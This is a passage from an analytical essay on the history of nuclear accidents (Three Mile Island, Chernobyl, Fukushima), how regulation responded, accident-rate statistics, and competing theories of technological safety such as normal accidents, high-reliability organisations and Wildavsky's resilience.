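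Studying precursors is one way to estimate the remaining risk. In 1982 J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka published a review for the NRC of 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage, and estimated that such damage had been likely once in roughly 220 to 600 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. INPO objected that the new estimate was far too high. The NRC still runs a precursor programme, which it describes in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

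### The cost of the response

After the accident, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, and companies had to redesign half-built plants. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that reactors finished after the accident typically took more than twice as long and cost more than twice as much to build as earlier ones. During construction, owners paid interest on the money they had borrowed, at rates that sometimes exceeded 15 percent in the early 1980s.

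The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an extreme case. In the 1960s its owner expected to build it for less than $100 million. After Three Mile Island the plant needed a workable evacuation plan, but local and state officials refused to take part in one because they thought Long Island could not be evacuated in time. The owner finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, tested it at low power and agreed in 1989 to close it.

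American companies cancelled about 50 reactors between 1980 and 1984, but the nuclear boom had ended before the accident at Three Mile Island. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected, and reactors were becoming more expensive. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the cost of building a given amount of nuclear capacity more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, after allowing for inflation. The oil spill commission gave the accident too much weight when it attributed the industry's failure to grow for more than three decades to the reaction to Three Mile Island.

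Critics argue that the response to Three Mile Island did more harm than the accident. Most researchers detected no health effects from the accident. Edson Severnini studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which closed its reactors in 1985 under pressure from the NRC over safety. Coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity. Severnini estimated in 2017 that babies' average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places where coal pollution rose most.

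The rules were meant to prevent a worse accident, though, so it is unfair to compare them only with the harm this one did. A worse accident had been possible, since half the core had melted and the operators had spent hours not knowing what was wrong. It would be better to weigh each rule's cost against the risk it removed. A valve indicator or a clearer procedure would probably pass that test easily, but it is much less clear that every redesign of a half-built plant would.

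Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of reactors, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, including an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, supports the order's call for quick action and asks the agency to fit its rules more closely to measured risk. Only two of the reactors that the NRC has approved for construction since 1978 have gone into commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

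## Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners rewrote their emergency procedures and began to study one another's mishaps. The Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soviet engineers already knew of the faults that destroyed the reactor.

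### Why the Chernobyl reactor ran away

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. They used graphite to slow neutrons, which makes the neutrons better at splitting uranium, and ordinary water to carry away the heat. In most other power reactors the water does both jobs, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite kept slowing neutrons even when the water boiled, and the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so boiling sped up the reaction. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being bubbles of steam.

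Hotter fuel had the opposite effect, reducing power by absorbing more neutrons. At full power, this effect was strong enough to keep the reactor stable. Below about 20 percent of full power, the steam had the greater effect, and a small rise in power could cause a further rise.

A large enough boost would let the reaction grow without the delayed neutrons that had kept Chicago Pile-1 slow enough to control. Turning all the water in an RBMK's core to steam could provide four or five times the boost needed. The designers had calculated that, before all the water was gone, the effect would reverse and shut the reactor down.

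On 25 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators began to reduce the power of the fourth reactor to test whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could run the pumps until the diesel generators started. The electricity grid's controllers delayed them, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. Xenon, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. After midnight the power fell to about 1 percent of its maximum. The operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again, then went ahead with the test although the reactor had reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the 700 in the test plan.

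At 1:23 a.m. the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, more water boiled, and the power began to rise. Within a minute someone pressed the emergency button to insert the control rods.

Most of the rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite. Pressing the emergency button therefore sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core before the rods could slow it down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

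The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15. Later calculations showed that with only seven, the descending rods would add to the reaction for the first eight seconds. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of inserted rods was about 50 metres from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought the minimum was meant to help them spread the power evenly, and did not know that the shutdown system depended on it.

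Soviet experts calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. The fuel shattered, and a steam explosion lifted the reactor's massive lid. The enclosure around the core could not withstand more than two of the core's nearly 1,700 fuel channels bursting.

Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and about 135,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed.

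### The earlier warnings

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. The reactor had been running with far fewer than 15 control rods inserted. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A commission set up after the accident understood that the design was at fault and in 1976 recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but nobody told the operators of other RBMKs the real cause.

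Engineers discovered the fault in the control rods in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The chief designer informed the other plants, so secrecy does not explain why the fault went uncorrected. He promised to change the design and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could pull out completely, but neither measure was carried out. Many engineers apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

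A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that the Chernobyl reactor had violated many of the safety standards in force when it was designed, including a requirement for rapid emergency shutdown. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for designing the reactor.

The Soviet government announced its main technical changes less than six weeks after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Operators had to keep more rods in the core, and engineers added fixed absorbers to weaken the effect of steam. They later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. The first steps came quickly because engineers had already proposed many of the remedies.

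### How the official account changed

In August 1986 Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident to more than 500 specialists in Vienna. The IAEA's advisers wrote its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) in the following week. They praised the Soviet presentation as "frank and open" and attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors", made worse by features of the reactor. The Soviet experts had not mentioned the fault in the control rods. Western analysts worked out that something else must have added to the power surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987.

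In 1992 the advisers changed their minds about several of the errors:

| Operators' action | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A crucial violation | Required at low power; the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
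| Left too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but they did not know how dangerous it was |

The 1992 report put more blame on the design and Soviet regulation, but still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison, thought the new version was wrong too. In NEI Magazine, he disputed its claim that the high water flow caused boiling at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable.

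The advisers admitted that nobody might ever know exactly what started the surge. They thought this mattered little, since a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have caused much the same accident. Their argument also makes it hard to put most of the blame on the operators, because a reactor that several ordinary faults could destroy would have been dangerous even with a more careful crew.

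### Safety culture

The 1986 report introduced the term "safety culture", and many people began using it without agreeing on what it meant. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

The definition covers both the framework that managers create, such as training and clear responsibilities, and how staff respond to it. Following good procedures mechanically is not enough. At Chernobyl, for example, operators had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system for the test. When the grid's controllers delayed the test, the operators left the system disconnected for 11 hours. This did not contribute to the explosion, but the advisers saw it as evidence of a poor safety culture because nobody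 seems to have minded running the reactor without the system.

Attitudes are hard to measure, and the advisers expected every company to say it already followed their recommendations, so they listed questions about things an inspector could check. Even so, a bad safety culture is much easier to diagnose after an accident than before one.

### The conventions and the operators' association

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments adopted two conventions in response on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, but agreements on how to run reactors took much longer.

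| Agreement | Time after Chernobyl | What it requires | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification convention, September 1986 | 5 months | Governments must promptly report accidents that could affect other countries | Punish a government that stays silent |
| Assistance convention, September 1986 | 5 months | Governments must answer requests for help | Make them provide it |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators, May 1989 | 3 years | Members share experience and accept reviews by other operators | Close a reactor or fine its owner |
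| Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years | Governments must have a regulator, report on safety and answer other members' questions | Send inspectors without an invitation or impose penalties |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Governments were more willing to promise to share information than to let foreigners judge their reactors. The convention requires them to improve unsafe plants, or close those they cannot improve, but each government judges its own plants and may consider its need for electricity when choosing a closing date.

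The operators' association works much like INPO, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, but an operator in a country with a weak regulator has less to fear if it ignores other operators' advice.

### Fukushima

Japan had joined all these arrangements by the time a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off its north-east coast on 11 March 2011. The three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off outside electricity, so diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant, disabling most of the generators, the switchboards and, in several units, the batteries.

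The fuel was still producing heat, and the operators had almost no way to cool it. The three cores melted, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel blew apart three reactor buildings. The reactors had several layers of protection, but one flood disabled most of them. Two other reactors at the plant survived largely because one air-cooled generator did not need the wrecked seawater pumps.

About 150,000 people had to leave the area. No one died of acute radiation sickness, but the local government attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath.

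TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, had known for years that a large tsunami was possible:

| Basis of estimate | Height of tsunami at the plant |
|---|---|
| Original design, from a 1960 tsunami | 3.1 metres |
| TEPCO's 2009 estimate, by the industry's standard method | 6.1 metres |
| TEPCO's trial calculation of 2007–09 | about 15 metres |
| Flood of 11 March 2011 | about 14 metres |

The main buildings stood only 10 metres above the sea. The trial calculation assumed a large earthquake directly offshore, which government seismologists had said in 2002 was possible. The standard method left out such an earthquake because none had been recorded there. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO raised some pump motors to suit the 6.1-metre estimate but took no interim precautions against the larger wave in the trial calculation. It asked a society of civil engineers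 to review the forecast, and the review was still under way when the tsunami came.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade". Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator told companies that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, and then asked them to write the justification for this advice. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to effectively separate regulation from promotion, but other members could only ask Japan about this arrangement.

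The regulator also failed to pass on American measures for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. Floods at other plants had also been warnings. A storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at a plant near Madras.

Watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground would have been sensible even if the chance of a 15-metre wave was small. TEPCO's defenders argue that the forecast was too speculative to act on, and in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, agreeing that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a tsunami. But proving a crime requires stronger evidence than deciding to take a precaution.

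The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. His explanation is less convincing than the report's evidence about the regulator. The Onagawa plant, built by another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake, but it stood almost 15 metres above the sea and its reactors shut down safely.

The commission suspected that the earthquake had also damaged one reactor's pipes before the tsunami arrived. If so, better flood defences alone would not protect similar plants. In 2015 the IAEA found no sign that the earthquake had seriously damaged safety equipment, but high radiation has kept people from inspecting many of the relevant parts.

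### Changes after Fukushima

Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its July 2013 rules required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and plans for handling a melting core. Reactors had to meet these rules before restarting, and the first restarted in August 2015. In November 2024 the authority rejected a reactor for the first time, because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

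European governments ran "stress tests" on their reactors in 2011 and 2012. Engineers assumed that an earthquake or flood had cut off power and cooling, and worked out how long staff would have before the fuel was in danger. The European Commission reported that staff at four reactors would have less than an hour.

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to prepare for losing all their normal power. Companies bought portable pumps and generators and set up two national depots that can deliver more within about a day. This equipment helps even if nobody predicted the cause of the blackout. But in January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3–2 against requiring plants to protect the equipment from newly estimated floods and earthquakes more severe than the plants were originally designed to withstand.

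Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require improvements to old reactors. Members could not agree, and in February 2015 they adopted a declaration with no legal force instead.

### How often severe accidents happen

Commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011 and have run for roughly 6,000 since. Three accidents have melted a large part of a big power reactor's core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This gives a rate of

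$$\frac{3}{20{,}500} \approx \frac{1}{6{,}800}$$

per reactor-year, or about one accident every 16 years with a little over 400 reactors running.

The estimate depends on which events are counted. Counting all five reactors that melted down in these accidents gives a rate of one in 4,100. Counting only the two accidents that released large amounts of radioactivity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, gives about one in 10,000. Including smaller meltdowns at early reactors in the United States, Switzerland and France would raise the rate.

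Three accidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 33,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. The Reactor Safety Study's 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 is within this range. If that estimate were right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance of three or more accidents by now.

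Reactors also differ too much for one accident rate to fit them all. The fault in Chernobyl's control rods, for example, is little help in estimating the risk at a French plant. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used a statistical method that gives more weight to recent accidents, and found in 2014 that Fukushima had raised the estimated risk for the following year tenfold.

Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the ways a plant might fail, but they may leave some out. Fukushima's risk assessment did not include flooding inside the buildings.

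The lack of a severe accident since 2011 is weak evidence that the new precautions work. At the earlier rate of three severe accidents in 14,500 reactor-years, the chance of having none in the next 6,000 reactor-years would have been about 30 percent.

### American regulation in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, four years before his term ended. The month before, Trump had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that radiation is harmful in proportion to the dose, even at very low doses. Rules based on this assumption require companies to reduce exposures that may do no harm, but studies cannot easily show whether such small doses are safe.

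Another order directed the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence, and aimed to start three by 4 July 2026. In January 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without publishing the new version, and had removed hundreds of pages of security requirements.

The department therefore both promotes the test reactors and judges their safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress split it up. Supporters reply that the reactors are mostly small, so an accident would release much less radioactivity than one at a large power station. That argument is reasonable for a remote test site but weaker for the commercial plants that may follow, because the president also told the NRC to create a faster path to approval for designs the department has tested.

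## Trial and error or anticipation: the debate since the 1960s

The case for small test reactors rests on an older idea, that learning from failures is acceptable if the failures are small. Since the 1960s, engineers and social scientists have disagreed about how widely this idea applies, and what to do when a single failure might cause too much harm.

### System safety

Designers had long improved aircraft by flying them and fixing what broke. When the US Air Force began building long-range nuclear missiles in the 1950s, nobody wanted to have to learn from an accidental launch. Even failures without a nuclear explosion were expensive. In 1963 and 1964, four Atlas missiles blew up in their silos while crews were practising loading propellant.

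Engineers on missile and space programmes were already developing an alternative, system safety, which means looking for hazards before building anything. Engineers start from an outcome they want to avoid, such as an unauthorised launch, and work back to the faults and mistakes that could cause it. They then try to design each hazard out. If they cannot, they add a safety device or a warning, and they rely on training and procedures only as a last resort. In the early 1960s Bell Laboratories invented the fault tree to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. In 1969 the Defense Department made hazard analysis a general requirement in its standard MIL-STD-882.

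There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which is some evidence for the method. Its weakness is that engineers can analyse only the accidents they think of. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part had worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

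A calculated risk is also hard to check against experience when accidents are rare, as with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts. Removing a hazard avoids this problem, which is another argument for Trevor Kletz's advice to chemical companies to store less of anything dangerous.

### The Collingridge dilemma

System safety depends on foreseeing harm. David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people usually cannot foresee a technology's social effects while it is new and easy to change. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought that one of the motor car's worst problems was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time a technology's effects are clear, Collingridge argued, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem became known as the Collingridge dilemma.

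Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. He blamed inflexibility on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. Suppose an electricity company can build one huge power station in twelve years or ten small ones in three years each. If the design turns out to be faulty, a company building small stations can stop after the first. But keeping the decision reversible can be expensive, because if the design is sound, the company may pay more for its electricity than it would have with the huge station.

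Governments sometimes fail to control a technology early even when experts have warned of its dangers, which is a difficulty for Collingridge's argument. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. By the time governments acted, manufacturers had designed engines around leaded petrol and refiners had built plants to make it, much as Collingridge described. But public-health experts had warned of the danger in 1925, when lead would have been much easier to abandon.

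Late control is sometimes possible too. In 1974 two scientists predicted that the gases in aerosol sprays would damage the ozone layer. Substitutes were cheap, and the United States banned most such sprays before anyone had direct evidence of harm. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is real but varies greatly from one issue to another.

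### Normal accidents

Three Mile Island convinced the sociologist Charles Perrow that some accidents would happen however hard people tried to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traced such accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes another, leaving people little chance to step in.

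| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable interactions | Most factories | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear plants |

A nuclear plant is hard to understand and can fail too fast for anyone to stop it. A university is also complex, but if a lecturer is ill, someone else can teach the class. A dam may fail too fast to stop, but engineers can understand why. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have dealt with any of the four on its own.

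Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

Perrow also thought that such systems needed two incompatible kinds of management. Their tight coupling requires quick, uniform responses directed from the centre, but operators also need the freedom to work out what is happening and improvise, because the systems are complex. He concluded that society should abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, including nuclear power, unless designers could make them much simpler and more loosely coupled.

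Perrow acknowledged that the worst accidents since 1984 mostly don't fit his theory. He considered Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster avoidable, because managers, designers and workers had made large mistakes. He said the same of Fukushima in *Normal Accidents* (The Montreal Review). Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them. If so, unforeseeable interactions are a smaller problem than ignored warnings. That does not necessarily justify keeping the systems Perrow wanted to abandon, since organisations may go on ignoring warnings.

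Leveson and colleagues, who defend the engineering approach, make the more basic criticism that Perrow classified whole industries instead of particular designs, and that his classification does not predict accident rates well. He put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems and mining among the safer ones, yet airlines have very few accidents and mining has a long history of them. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

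They also point out that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system's parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Backup equipment is only one way to make a system safer, and often one of the least effective. Using a less dangerous material or removing an unnecessary connection can make the system both safer and simpler.

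### Caution first, then learning

Morone and Woodhouse instead asked why civilian technology, despite its dangers, had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. Luck was part of their answer, but they also found that regulators had often combined caution with learning.

Their best example was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, banned six classes of experiment. It allowed others only in secure laboratories and with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside.

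Researchers then deliberately tested some of the worst possibilities. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. As such results came in and ordinary experiments caused no harm, officials gradually relaxed the rules and eventually dropped most of them. The rules for nuclear power, by contrast, grew stricter. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks themselves, because a flask of bacteria is much easier to contain and test than a melting reactor.

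Where ordinary trial and error would not work, they advised changing the situation so that learning became possible:

| Obstacle | Adjustment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An error could be disastrous | Limit the possible damage first | Weakened bacteria in secure laboratories |
| Results come too slowly | Try several approaches at once | Enriching uranium during the Second World War |
| Causes are unclear | Run a controlled pilot programme | Income-support experiments in the 1970s |
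| There is no time to learn during a crisis | Practise in a simulator | Training pilots for emergencies |

This is sensible advice, but it is least useful where the danger is greatest. Nobody can experiment on the whole atmosphere inside a secure laboratory, and Morone and Woodhouse conceded that no country had yet done more about global warming than study it. They also could not say how much caution was enough. Their evidence is limited too, because they chose a country that had avoided catastrophe and then looked for the reasons, which left out any country with similar policies and worse luck.

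### Wildavsky and trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that society was already too cautious. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident had proved him wrong.

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means discovering dangers through experience and recovering from them. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they have shown it to be harmless. He argued that much of the knowledge needed to make a thing safe comes only from using it, and that the same thing often both causes and prevents harm. For example, a regulator who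 blocks a new drug prevents its side effects but also leaves patients with the disease it treats.

Wildavsky's argument is strongest when delay leads to deaths, as it did in the long fight over airbags. He also pointed out that people in richer countries live longer and recover better from disasters, even though those countries have introduced more new technology.

Wildavsky did allow exceptions. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had already written that if a slight error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover".

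Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", and argued that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A company's bankruptcy, for example, can strengthen an economy because other companies learn from it. This reasoning gives no reason to accept a trial that could destroy the whole system. He usually preferred resilience when prediction was poor, but that preference gives little help when a danger is both hard to predict and catastrophic.

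Short, a sociologist, objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without asking who received them. A factory's neighbours may suffer from an error while its customers enjoy the benefits. Short also doubted that companies would learn from mistakes when hiding them was more profitable. And he rejected the argument that since life expectancy is rising, new hazards must be making society safer. Some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation.

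### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that could not safely learn by trial and error. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the researchers were drawn partly by groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, writes that the researchers rejected Wildavsky's view that trial and error was the best way to manage risk. They chose air traffic control, an electricity company's power grid and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, all with excellent records.

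*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) presented aircraft carriers as a challenge to predictions that such organisations would eventually fail spectacularly. Carriers performed very well even though they landed jets on a short, crowded deck with young and mostly inexperienced crews, and about half of the officers left each year.

Part of the explanation was that several people checked each important task. At least three people controlled the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The captain set the goals and the sailors made urgent decisions themselves, so the ship seemed to combine the two kinds of management that Perrow thought incompatible.

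The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, including several during the Cuban missile crisis, even though the military had strict discipline, plenty of backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident. In October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a Wisconsin airfield, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

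Some near misses came from the safeguards themselves. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the base, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had produced a nuclear explosion and destroyed the base, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it might in a Soviet attack.

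Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He added that military units often protected their reputations instead of learning from mistakes. The Berkeley researchers could reply that there had been no accidental nuclear war. Leveson and colleagues point out that the near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked.

They also criticise the Berkeley studies. The researchers chose organisations for their success, so they could not tell whether less successful ones did the same things. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing in bad weather, but a company under pressure to produce has less freedom to stop. The organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. American air traffic control, for example, had stayed largely unchanged for about 30 years. Morone and Woodhouse likewise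 thought that air traffic control was a special case and that freedom from error was unrealistic for most dangerous technologies.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both theories could be right about the same organisation at different times. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile them this way. An organisation starts with good procedures, but staff gradually take shortcuts that seem harmless. Then an unusual event requires everyone to work closely together again, and they no longer can. Scott Snook called this "practical drift" and used it to explain how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people.

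Calling an accident inevitable is not very informative without a rate. If accidents happen at random, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number a year. At one accident every 50 years, the chance over 50 years is 63 percent. At one every 10,000 years, it is 0.5 percent. Perrow could call both accidents inevitable, but only one would be a good reason to abandon the technology.

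To test Perrow's theory fairly, researchers would need to classify designs by complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. To test the Berkeley theory, they would need to choose organisations without regard to their success, measure their practices and then wait to see which had accidents. This is feasible for common accidents, such as those at refineries, but not for nuclear war, where researchers have to estimate how close each near miss came to war.

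Suppose each of 20 serious near misses had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster every time would be 12 percent. If the risk were one in 1,000, it would be 98 percent. The clean record therefore favours the lower risk by about eight to one, but someone who already had good reason to believe the higher one might still believe it. Knowing what stopped each incident from becoming a disaster would help more. The system was probably robust if several independent protections remained, but probably just lucky if everything depended on one officer reaching the runway in time.

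Settling the dispute over Wildavsky's views requires comparing the harm caused by trying technologies too early with the harm caused by waiting. Researchers can attempt this for drugs or car parts, because countries adopt them at different times, but not for a failure from which nobody could recover. Before allowing a trial that risked such a failure, people would have to judge from the technology itself how far the failure could spread and whether anything would stop it.

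## How long learning and governance took in the four industries

Trial and error is easier to accept when people learn quickly from each error. Investigators in the four industries often worked out what had caused an accident within a year or two, but creating laws and agencies to act on such lessons usually took decades.

### When the laws and agencies arrived

These dates are for the United States, and the numbers in brackets are years since the first notable deaths.

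| | Aviation | Cars | Nuclear power | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1914 | 1896 | 1957 | 1920 |
| First notable deaths | 1908 | 1899 | 1961 | 1947 |
| First national safety law | 1926 (18) | 1966 (67) | 1954 (7 before) | 1990 (43) |
| Today's regulator | 1958 (50) | 1970 (71) | 1975 (14) | None of its own |
| Independent investigator | 1975 (67) | 1975 (76) | None | 1998 (51) |
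| Binding international agreement | 1944 (36) | 1949 (50) | 1994 (33) | None |

Most of these dates depend on which events we choose to count. Commercial use begins with the first scheduled airline, the first American cars built for sale in any number, the Shippingport nuclear power station and the first plant to make a chemical from petroleum. Companies had been making dangerous chemicals for more than a century by 1920, so an earlier date for the chemical industry would also be reasonable. The first deaths are those of Thomas Selfridge, Henry Bliss, the three men at the Army's SL-1 reactor and the people killed by the explosion in Texas City's harbour.

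Each industry's law is the first that dealt specifically with its safety. For chemicals, that is the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, because the 1986 right-to-know Act did not require companies to run their plants more safely. An investigator counts only if it is outside both the regulator and the department above it. The NTSB has met this test since 1975, although it investigates only selected road crashes. A treaty counts only if the United States has joined it and it sets safety requirements. For cars, that is a 1949 convention on road traffic, which has rules on brakes and lights.

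The median of the thirteen gaps is 50 years, but choosing different start or end events would change some of them a great deal. Counting the Commerce Department, which regulated aviation from 1926, as aviation's regulator would cut the gap before regulation from 50 years to 18. Measuring from 1921, when an explosion at a fertiliser works in Oppau, Germany, killed more than 500 people, would raise the chemical industry's gap before the first law from 43 years to 69.

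Expecting a national law soon after the first death is also a little unfair. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), Americans had only 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900, and 36 people died on the roads that year. Deaths passed 10,000 a year in 1918, and Congress still took another 48 years to regulate car design.

Nuclear power is the exception, because Congress passed a law before anyone had died in an American reactor accident. But the industry still has no permanent independent investigator. The NRC investigates accidents at the plants it regulates, and President Carter had to appoint a separate commission after Three Mile Island.

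### How fast the risks fell

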